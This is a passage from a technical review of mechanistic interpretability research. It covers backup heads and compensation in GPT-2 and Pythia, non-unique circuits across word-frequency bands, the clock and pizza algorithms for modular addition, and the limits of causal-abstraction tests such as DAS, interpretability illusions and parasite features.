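Of 81 units, 68 had a slope γ clearly different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, meaning that they support the answer more as the original signal weakens. Ahmad and colleagues call these 52 units counterweights. Lines fitted at three strengths accounted for 65 to 91 per cent of the variation at new strengths, depending on the model. On IOI in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could affect followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights.

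The straight line is good evidence against a single switching point, but it doesn't rule out all switching. Each measurement averages over hundreds of prompts, so the line could look straight even if a unit switched on at a different strength on each prompt. A negative slope also doesn't imply that a unit opposes the answer in the intact model. If own is 2 and γ is −1, the unit contributes +1 normally and +2 when the signal is gone.

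The IOI backup heads fit this last pattern. Gong and colleagues found that they add 0.57 to the logit difference in the intact model and 1.68 after the name movers are ablated, so about a third of their eventual contribution is present before the ablation. The ablation lowered the overall logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29. When the team held the backup heads at their normal outputs, it fell by a further 0.57, which shows that the heads' response to the ablation partly compensates for the loss of the name movers.

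Both kinds of response can occur in one model. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M, one at a time. These heads fetch information from earlier in the text. The backup response grew, while copy suppression, the same kind of brake as head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, fell almost to zero.

Backup heads may also contribute to the low-overlap sheaves, although Chen, Jin and colleagues reject this explanation. Backup heads become active when the model is damaged, and DiscoGP sets most edges to zero during its search, so a sheaf can rely on a head that does little in the intact model.

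### Several components writing the answer

Redundant heads can also all be active before any damage. The three name movers of GPT-2 small all copy the right name at the same time. Suppose three such heads each add 2 to the logit difference. Any one of them is enough to choose the right name, so there are three accurate circuits with different final heads, but each recovers only a third of the model's logit difference. If heads write in parallel like this, many circuits should pass a test of accuracy and fewer should pass a stricter test of faithfulness. The Edge Pruning experiments with two training targets suggest this pattern.

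Rushing and Nanda discuss a more general version, the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, the residual stream holds an estimate of the answer, and each layer makes an update that tends to improve it. Many heads can do a job such as copying a name, and the first to detect that the job is needed may also signal that it is done. The IOI backup heads do copy names on other kinds of text. They also started copying on IOI when the researchers gave them the residual stream that the name movers normally receive. This version predicts that some heads able to do a job contribute less while another head is doing it, so it lies between parallel writing and a pure reserve.

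Rushing and Nanda also report evidence against the hypothesis. Previous-token and induction heads, which perform more basic functions, do not seem to be repaired. If redundancy is mainly a feature of late components, alternative circuits should agree more in the early layers. This is true of the two IOI sheaves, which share few edges, most of them in early layers.

### Freedom in the weights

Bayat Makou and colleagues point to another source of non-uniqueness, which is that many settings of a network's weights compute the same function. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) discusses this property, called degeneracy. For instance, an attention head's value and output weights affect the result only through their product, so doubling one and halving the other leaves the result unchanged. Singular learning theory, a mathematical account of degeneracy,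 predicts that networks that generalise well have more of it than their architecture alone implies.

This alone gives no reason to expect several circuits in one network, whether parallel or in reserve. Doubling and halving those weights does not change the head's output on any prompt, so every patching experiment gives the same result.

A narrower kind of degeneracy, in which a researcher can remove parts of the weights on some inputs without changing the output, is more relevant. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) presents a method that looks for such parts. If a part is unused on a task, every good circuit can leave it out. Alternative circuits arise when a researcher can remove either of two parts but not both. Removing the parts separately and then together would distinguish these cases, and measuring their contributions in the intact model would show whether both were active.

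### Dropout

Dropout sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training, which makes a model less likely to depend on any one of them. Wang and colleagues suggested dropout as a possible reason for GPT-2's backup heads. It could encourage either kind of redundancy, by spreading the answer over several active heads or by strengthening heads that become active when others fail.

Dropout cannot be the only cause, because the Chinchilla model that McGrath and colleagues studied was trained without it. They conjecture that training itself occasionally breaks components, so a model benefits from tolerating damage even without dropout.

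Dropout may even suppress one form of compensation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to cancel part of what the previous layer wrote. In Llama 3.1 8B, doubling a layer's contribution made the next layer oppose it more strongly. Removing the contribution could make the next layer write in the direction of the missing contribution, especially early in the model. This compensation operates all the time, not only after an intervention. GPT-2 and the Phi models do not show the pattern, and Patrawala and colleagues tentatively connect its absence with dropout.

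Model families differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weak evidence. A better experiment would train the same model with and without dropout, then measure later components before and after ablation. This would test whether dropout causes redundancy and, if so, what kind.

### Telling the explanations apart

Suppose A is the known route to the answer and B is a possible alternative. An experimenter can measure what B contributes in the intact model, and how much ablating B affects the answer before and after removing A.

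| Role of B | B's contribution while A works | How the effect of ablating B changes once A is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel writer | Helps | Stays the same |
| Pure reserve | None | Grows |
| Pure brake on A | Opposes the answer | Shrinks |

The last column is the basis of the method that Gong and colleagues propose, conditional co-ablation. For each component u and a removed set S, it computes

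growth(u) = size of u's ablation effect without S − size of u's ablation effect with S.

They prove that measurements of single components in the intact model can fail to distinguish a perfect backup from an irrelevant component. On IOI, their score ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best score computed from the intact model alone. The result was specific to the name movers. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, their score ranked the backup head higher only about 40 per cent of the time, slightly worse than chance.

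The same comparison would clarify what the low-overlap sheaves are. The experimenter would ablate the edges that only sheaf B uses, first in the intact model and then after removing the edges that only sheaf A uses. The shared edges would stay in place so that removing A's unique edges left B whole. The experimenter should measure the logit difference, which is more sensitive than accuracy.

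## Do different circuits mean different mechanisms?

Researchers who find different circuits for two kinds of input often conclude that the model processes them differently. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this inference by keeping the task the same and changing only how common the words in a prompt were. They found different circuits, but each worked about as well on the other kinds of words as on its own. They call this phantom specialisation and conclude that many subgraphs can implement one computation. Chen, Jin and colleagues instead take their low-overlap sheaves as evidence that a model has many competing mechanisms for one task.

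### One copying task, 75 circuits

The task is to continue a repeated list. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten distractor words, then the first five words again. The model should continue with the target. The words are unrelated in meaning, so the same procedure works for any of them. In the corrupted prompt, other random words replace the second occurrence of the five.

Bayat Makou and colleagues sorted words by their frequency in the Pile, the Pythia models' training text. They used four frequency bands of 703 lowercase words each, with the same mix of word lengths in every band. A fifth condition, the control, mixed the bands in proportion to natural frequency. They ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using fresh prompts for each run, which produced 75 circuits.

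In the four larger models, every circuit kept at least 80 per cent of the model's accuracy on its own condition. When any of the 75 circuits was removed, the model answered at most one of 225 test prompts correctly. The smallest model is a weaker test because it solves only 30 to 67 per cent of the prompts even when intact.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy kept by edges found in all five conditions |
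|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 71% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 67% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 53% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 45% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 14% |

The last column gives accuracy as a share of the complete circuit's accuracy. In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits from the same band share about 56 per cent of their edges, and two from different bands share about 54 per cent. A researcher who ran ACDC once per band would not see the variation within bands and might attribute all the differences between circuits to word frequency. Across the models, overlap is 0.013 to 0.032 higher within a band than between bands. This difference is statistically reliable, so word frequency influences which edges ACDC keeps, but most of the variation would occur without it.

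The edges found in only one condition are especially unstable. Between 87 and 93 per cent of them appeared in just one of the three runs, whereas 57 to 82 per cent of the edges common to all conditions appeared in all three. The single-condition edges also seem to be borderline choices, because 59 to 84 per cent of them would be left out of a circuit of the same size built from the edges with the highest EAP-IG scores.

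### Testing a circuit on another band's words

A structural difference matters more if it affects what a circuit can do. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore started with the core, the edges found in all five conditions, and added the edges specific to one condition b. They compared the gain in accuracy on b with the gain on the other four conditions:

TE(b) = [average of Δ(b → b′) over the other conditions b′] / Δ(b → b)

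Here Δ(b → b′) is the gain on condition b′ from adding b's edges. A transfer efficiency (TE) of 1 means the edges help every condition equally, and a value near 0 means they help only their own condition. In Pythia-1.4B, the added edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own condition and by 73.3 on the others, for a TE of 0.97. TE ranged from 0.81 to 0.97 across the five models. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 1 to 3 points.

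These gains are surprisingly large for edges that rarely recur. In all five models, the gain on the edges' own condition equals, to two decimal places, the gap between the core and the complete circuit. Either edges found in one condition can substitute for everything else the core lacks, or the test added all of a circuit's edges outside the core, including those shared with some other conditions. In the second case, TE shows that whole circuits transfer well but gives little evidence about the edges unique to one band.

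The averaging in TE also hides a difference between the two directions. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two lower-frequency bands scored 92.1 per cent on the two higher-frequency bands, while circuits from the higher bands scored only 71.7 per cent on the lower ones. This is probably because the circuits for rarer words are larger and contain most of the edges in the circuits for common words. The circuits are therefore not fully interchangeable, although the asymmetry does not require a separate mechanism for rare words.

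A shared subgraph can perform nearly as well as the complete circuit, which is a more direct sign of a common mechanism. In models above 70M, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions close at least 99 per cent of the accuracy gap between the strict core and the complete circuit. The strict core does much worse in larger models because it loses an edge if ACDC selects a substitute even once, as in the earlier example where any two of six edges suffice.

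Circuits have a small advantage on their own band, 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points, which is harder to interpret. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute it to resampling ablation, because it vanishes under zero ablation and is not statistically significant under mean ablation. But zero ablation leaves the three largest models' circuits with almost no accuracy to compare. Under mean ablation, the advantage in those models is larger, about 5 to 7 points, so the lack of significance does not show that the effect is absent.

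### Are the internal signals the same?

Interchange tests intervene on the intact model instead of comparing circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues took the residual stream at the last position of a prompt from one band and inserted it into a run on a prompt from another. The test succeeds if the model then outputs the first prompt's target. In the four larger models, the success rate, called interchange intervention accuracy, was at least 94 per cent for every pair of bands. Accuracy differed by at most 0.4 percentage points between swaps across bands and swaps within a band.

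These swaps worked best in late layers, which limits what they can show. The best layer was the final one in three models, layer 14 of 16 in Pythia-1B, and layer 22 of 24 in Pythia-1.4B. By then, the last position already contains most of the information about the answer. A successful swap shows that the remaining layers read this information in the same format for rare and common words, but the model could have computed it differently for each. Swapping an earlier signal, such as the one that marks which word followed the matching word, would test the computation.

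The roles of the attention heads are stronger evidence about the earlier steps. Language models typically copy repeated sequences with previous-token heads and induction heads, which also appear in the IOI circuit. Here the induction heads copy whatever followed the earlier occurrence of the current word. Both kinds of head are concentrated in the core. In Pythia-1.4B, all 25 heads that attend from the last position to the target are in the core. The edges found in only one condition more often involve heads that attend to the beginning of the text or spread their attention widely.

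The model's final answer emerges in later layers for low-frequency words than for high-frequency ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues converted the residual stream into token predictions after every layer and found that the answer emerged 61 to 72 per cent of the way through the model for high-frequency words and 78 to 90 per cent for low-frequency words. They treat this as a difference in processing within one mechanism, since the same circuits handle both kinds of word.

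### Could the tests have detected separate mechanisms?

Failing to find separate mechanisms is weak evidence against them unless the tests can detect them. To check the tests, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, where a cue at the start of the prompt determines which rule applies. Under one rule, the model must find an earlier occurrence of the last token and output the token after it. Under the other, it must ignore the rest of the prompt and look up the answer in a table memorised during training.

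Seven of the models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating attention heads broke the copying rule but spared the memorised one, and ablating MLP blocks did the reverse. The team then applied the same circuit tests to these six models:

| Measure | Same rule | Different rules |
|---|---|---|
| Edge overlap | 0.789 | 0.211 |
| Transfer | 0.999 | −0.056 |

The transfer figure for the same rule is the ratio of accuracies across repeated extractions, and the figure for different rules is a TE. The slightly negative TE means that adding the edges for one rule did not help with the other. The tests can therefore detect two mechanisms when one relies on attention and the other on MLP blocks, but they might miss a subtler difference. The team excluded the seventh model, which also used attention for its memorised rule, because its two routes did not separate cleanly.

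They also repeated the main experiment on subject–verb agreement, where the model must choose "is" or "are" despite a nearer noun of the opposite number. Across the three bands with matched word lengths, TE ranged from 0.94 to 0.99, and only Pythia-410M's circuits did significantly better on their own band, by 1.9 percentage points. The edges found in at least three of the five conditions again recovered nearly all of the accuracy. But circuits for rarer nouns were not consistently larger, and in four of the five models the circuits for common nouns transferred better. This supports the view that the asymmetry in the copying task came from circuit size. The replication did not include interchange tests.

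These experiments could miss some kinds of specialisation. The transfer test would reliably detect an advantage only if it exceeded 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. ACDC keeps or deletes each edge at all token positions together, so the test would not show whether two bands use the same edge at different positions. The method also cannot distinguish different signals within one component. Franco and colleagues' results on IOI suggest that this matters, because head 9.9 copies the name in both of their prompt families but relies on different signals to find it.

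### The clock and the pizza

A more basic limitation of transfer tests is that two different algorithms will both pass if each solves the entire task. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes such a case in small transformers trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 = 1.

Both algorithms place each number a on a circle, at the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w is a fixed angle per unit. On an ordinary clock face, w is 30 degrees. The clock algorithm adds the angles of a and b, which requires multiplying their coordinates:

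cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

The pizza algorithm instead takes the midpoint between the two points. The midpoint's direction depends on a + b, but its distance from the centre depends on a − b. The network then uses absolute values, which are easy for an MLP block to compute, to work out the sum. The two algorithms give each candidate answer c these logits:

clock: cos w(a + b − c)

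pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c)

The extra factor lowers the pizza algorithm's logit for the right answer when a and b are far apart on the circle. Both 0 + 1 and 10 + 3 equal 1 on a 12-hour clock. The clock algorithm gives the right answer a logit of 1 for both sums, while the pizza algorithm gives it 0.97 for the first and 0.26 for the second. For 1 + 7, the midpoint is the centre of the circle, which gives no information about the answer. Networks compensate by using several circles with different values of w.

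Zhong and colleagues compared two transformers that had learned the task, one with fixed, uniform attention and one with ordinary attention. They measured how similar the gradients of a logit with respect to the two inputs were. The pizza formula makes these gradients alike, while the clock formula generally makes them differ. The similarity was 99 per cent in the uniform-attention network and 33 per cent in the ordinary one. After they isolated individual circles in the uniform-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in its logits, compared with 75 per cent for the clock formula. Some other networks appeared to combine the two algorithms, using different formulas for different circles.

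Accuracy would not have distinguished a pizza network from a clock network, because both can solve every sum. Zhong and colleagues could tell them apart only because the two algorithms would produce different patterns in the logits and gradients.

Even this example is disputed. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) describes the clock and the pizza as two implementations of one more abstract algorithm. The paper compares this to implementing the same search algorithm with different data structures. The abstract algorithm resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. In the networks, each circle similarly narrows down the possible answers, and combining several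 circles makes one answer stand out.

In a later paper by largely the same team, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that the two kinds of network do not differ even in implementation. They analysed two of the models that Zhong and colleagues had released. They grouped neurons that respond to the same circle and examined each group's inputs together. In both networks, these inputs formed the filled disc expected of the pizza algorithm, and two dimensions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation.

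They also explain this mathematically. If each neuron's input is a wave in a plus a wave in b, the group can form a disc or a torus (a doughnut-shaped surface), but not the clock's circle, which requires products of the two inputs. They conclude that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in these networks. This is strong evidence against the original account of the clock network. However, similar inputs to one layer alone do not explain why the two networks' gradients differed so much.

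### The same repeated text by different routes

*Repetitions are not all alike* (Mahaut and Franzon, 2025) gives evidence of different mechanisms in a pretrained language model. Language models often get stuck repeating a phrase. Mahaut and Franzon gave Pythia models the beginnings of 16,000 human-written sentences and kept those that led to such loops, which was 82 per cent of them for Pythia-1.4B. For each loop, they wrote a second prompt that simply contained the repeated phrase twice. The model continued both prompts with the same text.

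The internal measurements differed between the two conditions. After a natural prompt, Pythia-1.4B's confidence in the repeated words was high from the start, and many heads contributed a little to the repetition. After a copied phrase, confidence began low and rose sharply once the phrase had appeared twice, and a few heads produced most of the repetition. Heads 4.4 and 9.9 contributed in both conditions, but 8.12 supported the repetition only after natural prompts and 10.2 only after copied phrases. When Mahaut and Franzon sampled less probable words from the model, it kept repeating the same phrase in the copied condition but tended to move to other phrases in the natural one.

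Bayat Makou and colleagues cite this as a case of genuine specialisation, in contrast to their own results, but it has not met the standard they set. Mahaut and Franzon estimated which token each head's output favoured, but did not ablate the heads or test whether a circuit for one condition worked in the other. The low initial confidence is partly due to the design, because the first measurement in the copied condition follows only one occurrence of the phrase. The two mechanisms also overlap, and in Pythia-70M the same two heads dominated in both conditions. The study makes separate mechanisms plausible, but a transfer test would show how separate they are.

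### One computation or many mechanisms?

These studies reach different verdicts partly because they define sameness differently:

| Study | Main criterion of sameness | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Bayat Makou and colleagues | Circuits work on each other's inputs, and internal values are interchangeable | One computation, many subgraphs |
| Chen, Jin and colleagues | Accurate, sparse and complete subgraphs use the same edges | Many mechanisms |
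| Zhong and colleagues | Logits and gradients follow the same formula | Two main algorithms |
| McCracken and colleagues | Networks follow the same abstract steps | One algorithm |
| Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues | Internal representations have the same shape | One algorithm |
| Mahaut and Franzon | Confidence, active heads and response to sampling are similar | Partly separate mechanisms |

The results of Bayat Makou and colleagues and those of Chen, Jin and colleagues are compatible. The first team compared circuits that ACDC happened to return, while the second penalised shared edges to find circuits as different as possible. Typical circuits can share half their edges even if a deliberate search finds two that share almost none. When Chen, Jin and colleagues ran ACDC on IOI without the penalty, its circuits also had a large common core of 174 edges. The teams also studied different models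 and tasks, and most of the sheaf experiments used zero ablation instead of resampling.

By one measure, the supposedly competing sheaves have more in common than the supposedly equivalent circuits do. With only the 11 edges common to all 20 penalised IOI sheaves, the model still answers more than 90 per cent of prompts correctly, whereas the strict core in Pythia-1.4B keeps only 14 per cent of its circuits' accuracy. The IOI test is much easier, since a guess between two names is right half the time, while a guess at the next word in a copied list is almost never right. Even so, this common core makes it hard to regard the sheaves as wholly separate mechanisms.

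Neither study has shown that a model contains several independent pathways to the answer. In both, the model can no longer do the task once one circuit is removed, even though many edges of the alternative circuits remain. Bayat Makou and colleagues say their results support two explanations for why the circuits differ: ACDC is unstable, and several subgraphs can perform equally well. They consider independent pathways possible but unproven, and say that proving them would require ablating several circuits. The claim that mechanisms compete within the model needs the same evidence.

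Both main criteria can give the wrong answer. Counting edges would treat two copies of the pizza algorithm in one network as different mechanisms because they use different components. Testing only transfer would treat the clock and pizza algorithms as the same mechanism. Transfer tests can show that a circuit is not specialised for one kind of input, but matching outputs don't establish that two circuits compute them in the same way.

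A better test of IOI sheaves A and B would repeat Wang and colleagues' patches for the position and identity of the repeated name inside each sheaf, to see whether both use the same signals. If one depended on position and the other on identity, they would be different algorithms for the same task. If both responded alike to these and similar changes, the low overlap would more likely reflect different wiring for the same computation.

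## Can one network match several high-level algorithms?

Alice and Bob interpreted the same XOR network as two different sets of logic gates, although they agreed on its circuit. Causal abstraction is the usual framework for testing such interpretations. Under this framework, an algorithm explains a network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect as changing the corresponding activations in the network. The number of algorithms that pass this test depends heavily on which mappings between variables and activations are allowed.

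### One variable, one map and one swap

Take an algorithm that adds three numbers in two steps. It computes S = a + b, its only intermediate variable, and then S + c. Suppose a network does the same sum with two hidden neurons:

h1 = a + b + 2c

h2 = 2a + 2b − c

output = (3h1 + h2) / 5

Neither neuron contains S by itself, but (h1 + 2h2)/5 always equals a + b. This formula maps the activations to S.

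An experimenter runs the algorithm and the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3), and takes the value of S from a source input, (4, 5, 1). In the algorithm, S changes from 3 to 9 and the output becomes 9 + 3 = 12. In the network, the experimenter changes the activations along the direction (1, 2), which carries S, and leaves the perpendicular direction unchanged.

| Change to the run on (1, 2, 3) | h1 | h2 | Output |
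|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Copy h1 from the source run | 11 | 3 | 7.2 |
| Copy h2 from the source run | 9 | 17 | 8.8 |
| Copy the value along (1, 2) from the source run | 15 | 15 | 12 |

Only the last swap agrees with the algorithm. The formula for interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), over N pairs of a base input b and a source input s, is

IIA = (1/N) Σ 1[ network(b, with S from s) = algorithm(b, with S from s) ],

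where 1[…] is 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 otherwise.

In a real model nobody knows the direction beforehand. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to learn it. DAS rotates the activation space so that a variable can occupy a direction instead of a neuron. For a direction v of length 1, the patched activations are

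h_patched = h_base + [v · (h_source − h_base)] v

Gradient descent adjusts the rotation until the patched network gives the algorithm's answers, while the network's weights stay fixed. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a later version that also learns how many dimensions to use for the variable.

In two small tasks, DAS found perfect alignments for a variable meaning "these two items are equal" and for one meaning "this word entails that one". Geiger, Wu and colleagues could break the entailment variable down into representations of the individual words, but they could not do the same with the equality variable. A perfect score for one variable therefore doesn't rule out a more detailed description of the same activations.

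### Aligning any algorithm with any network

A rotation is a very restricted kind of map, and the definition of causal abstraction does not require one. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task then aligns perfectly with any network that meets five assumptions:

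| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Countable inputs | Someone could list the possible inputs one by one, as with finite texts or digital images |
| No lost information | Different inputs give different activations in every layer |
| Reachable outputs | For every possible answer, each layer has some state that produces it |
| Enough room | The network can hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer |
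| Competence | The network solves the task |

These assumptions are mild. Sutter, Minder and colleagues also prove that, with probability 1, a transformer with random weights loses no information if it computes with exact real numbers.

The proof builds the map in two parts, first for ordinary runs and then for swaps. Because the inputs are countable, the map can give each one its own number and write that number into every coordinate of the transformed activations. The coordinate assigned to S then identifies the whole input, and therefore S. In the sum network, a swap can put the number for (4, 5, 1) in that coordinate and the number for (1, 2, 3) in the others, a combination that no ordinary run produces. The map can send this combination back to any unused hidden state, so the proof uses one from which the network outputs 12, the algorithm's answer. An unused one is always available because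 there are uncountably many such states and only countably many combinations.

The network does not need to compute S, because the map performs the algorithm's computation. The existence of a perfect map is therefore no evidence that a network uses the algorithm. But the theorem does not show that anyone could learn such a map from a limited number of examples, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues describe their construction as a form of extreme overfitting.

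### Untrained models that pass the test

They also showed that learnable maps can do much the same. Their non-linear maps were reversible neural networks, whose inverse is easy to compute. One task was to decide whether (x1 = x2) has the same truth value as (x3 = x4), where each x is a list of four numbers. When the map was a rotation, IIA for the two equality variables fell sharply in the last of three hidden layers, which would suggest that the network no longer represents them there. With a non-linear map, IIA was close to perfect in every layer. The most complex map still reached an IIA of over 80 per cent on a network with random weights.

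Alignment failed for one algorithm, which simply stores x1. It scored about 50 per cent with every map, although the theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists. When the team cut the training set from 1.28 million swaps to 1,000, the non-linear map fitted the smaller set almost perfectly, so the map's limited capacity was probably the obstacle.

One experiment on IOI used an algorithm with a single variable, which records the order of the names. If the giver is the first person mentioned, the algorithm outputs the second name, and otherwise the first. The experiment aligned this algorithm with Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters by swapping half the dimensions of a middle layer. The alignment was perfect for randomly initialised models of every size. It also worked, though less well, for the fully trained 31M and 70M models, which never learn the task.

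A model that can't do a task can still match an algorithm that can, because IIA counts only runs in which the experimenter makes a swap, and the map can correct the model's answers in those runs. Without a swap, applying the map and then its inverse changes nothing, so the model's answers stay wrong. Comparing IIA with the model's ordinary accuracy is therefore a simple safeguard against such matches.

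### Which maps should count?

The obvious response is to go back to linear maps, such as rotations. A rotation seems to reflect what the model has learned better than a non-linear map does, an intuition that Sutter, Minder and colleagues share but say they cannot justify formally. In the 410M model, the rotation's IIA rose during training roughly in line with the model's accuracy, while an eight-layer non-linear map had an IIA of nearly 100 per cent from the start. However, even rotations sometimes had a higher IIA than the model's accuracy.

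Whether linearity is a safe assumption is an empirical question. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites small recurrent networks whose representations are clearly non-linear, but reports no known case of a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. If such cases exist, a researcher who allows only linear maps will miss them.

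Researchers can also require the map to work on new inputs. The first IOI experiments used different sentences for training and testing, but the same names in both. When the team tested with different names, the alignment with the untrained 410M model failed, while the trained model still had a perfect alignment with a non-linear map and a fairly good one with a rotation. This is the best evidence that a restriction can separate what a model has learned from what the map has learned. Researchers have to choose the new inputs carefully, though, since unseen sentences alone did not expose the problem.

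Generalisation does not choose between algorithms, though. If two algorithms both describe a trained network correctly, both should generalise.

Researchers could also prefer simple maps. In the 410M model, non-linear maps with just one or two layers reached perfect scores only later in training, so the complexity of the simplest successful map may be more informative than any single score. But researchers have not agreed on how to weigh a map's complexity against its accuracy, and they never settled the same question for probes.

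*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* further restricts linear maps by requiring that they never lengthen a vector, either when mapping into the simplified description or back. This limits how much a map can amplify a faint signal. Rotations still meet this requirement, however, and researchers have argued since 2023 about whether they are safe.

### Patching a dormant pathway

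Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argued that patching along a learned direction can create an "interpretability illusion". Their example is a network that copies its input x by way of three hidden neurons:

h1 = x, h2 = 0, h3 = x

output = 0·h1 + 2·h2 + 1·h3

The neuron h1 varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The neuron h2 is connected but dormant, because it is always 0. All the information passes through h3. Suppose an experimenter patches a run on x = 1 with values from a run on x = 5:

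| Direction patched | Activations (h1, h2, h3) | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h1 and h2 in equal parts, (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Their difference, (1, −1, 0)/√2 | (3, −2, 1) | −3 |
| h3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |

Patching h1 or h2 alone has no effect, but patching their equal mixture makes the output 5, exactly as if the mixture carried the input. The two runs differ along h1, and the patch writes part of that difference into h2, which affects the output. The patch leaves h3, the neuron that normally carries the input to the output, unchanged. The mixture and h3 score equally well on IIA.

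Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept the algebra but reject the word "illusion". Makelov, Lange and Nanda detect illusions by splitting a direction into a part that the next layer's weights map to zero and the remainder. If patching only the remainder has a much smaller effect than patching the whole direction, they consider the direction illusory. Wu, Geiger and colleagues applied this test to h3, which both sides regard as genuine. The remainder is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along it gives an output of only 1.8, so the test wrongly classifies h3 as illusory.

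The same calculation for the mixture gives 2.6, so the supposed illusion does better on this test than the genuine direction. But this result depends on scale. Wu, Geiger and colleagues left the readable part at its shortened length and wrote that rescaling it to length 1, as the original code does, would make the discrepancy larger. In this network, rescaling removes the discrepancy, since both readable parts then point along the output weights and patching either one gives 5. Neither version of the test can be used to tell h3 from the mixture.

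Their broader point does not depend on this example. Real inputs produce activations that vary in some directions, and later weights ignore some directions. These two sets of directions need not be perpendicular, so a genuine representation will usually have some component that the next layer ignores.

Patching the mixture produces a state, (3, 2, 1), that no input produces, but that is not enough on its own to reject the mixture, because patching h3 also produces such a state, (1, 0, 5). *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant et al., 2025) distinguishes harmless departures of this kind from those that activate hidden pathways.

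Wu, Geiger and colleagues prefer to see the mixture as a second valid abstraction. They compare the network to the formula x − x + x, which copies x in two ways. The table supports this comparison, since the two directions made from h1 and h2 change the output by +4 and −4, and h3 changes it by +4.

Ablation gives a reason to prefer h3. Setting both h1 and h2 to zero keeps the output at 1, while setting h3 to zero changes it to 0. But this test works only if the experimenter removes the whole plane of h1 and h2. Removing just the mixture leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1) and changes the output to 0, which makes the mixture look essential.

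They also found the evidence from real models weak. In GPT-2's MLP activations, the learned directions for name position on IOI had an IIA of at most 4.2 per cent, although the model answers 91.6 per cent of prompts correctly. The reported effects looked larger because Makelov, Lange and Nanda measured the fall in the logit difference, which can be large without changing any answers. In an experiment on factual recall, they trained a separate direction for each pair of facts. Each direction only had to match an algorithm that returns the source prompt's answer, and almost any model would match that algorithm.

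### Spurious variables in larger models

Evidence from 2026 strengthens the original worry. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe a parasite feature, in which the map joins a direction that separates the inputs to an unrelated direction that steers the output. For example, suppose g is −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one, and the model uses a plural verb if n is positive. "The man" gives (g, n) = (−1, −1) and "the woman" gives (1, −1), so both get singular verbs. Now use the linear map

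z1 = g, z2 = n − g

Replacing the z1 value for "the man" with the one for "the woman" changes (z1, z2) from (−1, 0) to (1, 0). Converting back gives n = z2 + z1 = 1, so the verb becomes plural. The subject's gender appears to control the verb's number, but it doesn't in English or in the model.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can always do this if the inputs form tight, well-separated clusters along one direction and another direction steers the output reliably enough. Under stricter conditions, a rotation can too. They then trained maps only slightly more flexible than rotations and found the gender effect in Pythia-1B on held-out sentences. Testing on new sentences did not expose it because they have the same geometry that the map uses.

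Some parasites look plausible, unlike that gender rule, which no researcher would propose. When a person adds 27 and 64, the ones digits produce a carry. If Llama-3.1-8B stored the carry as a variable, swapping in "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change its answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable. The more flexible map appeared to find one, but removing the two dimensions it used only lowered accuracy on addition from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, little worse than removing two random dimensions. The team could also use the same carry signal to shift answers by amounts other than 10. They acknowledge that the model could have compensated for the removal, but together these results make it unlikely that they had found the variable the model uses to carry.

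They also recommend comparing the direction along which a variable varies with the direction that affects the output. For ordinary subject–verb agreement, the direction that separates singular from plural subjects roughly coincided with the one that steers the verb, while in the two parasitic cases the directions were perpendicular. A moderate angle is not suspicious in itself. In the sum network, the map is correct even though S varies along (1, 2) and the output depends on the component along (3, 1), which is 45 degrees away.

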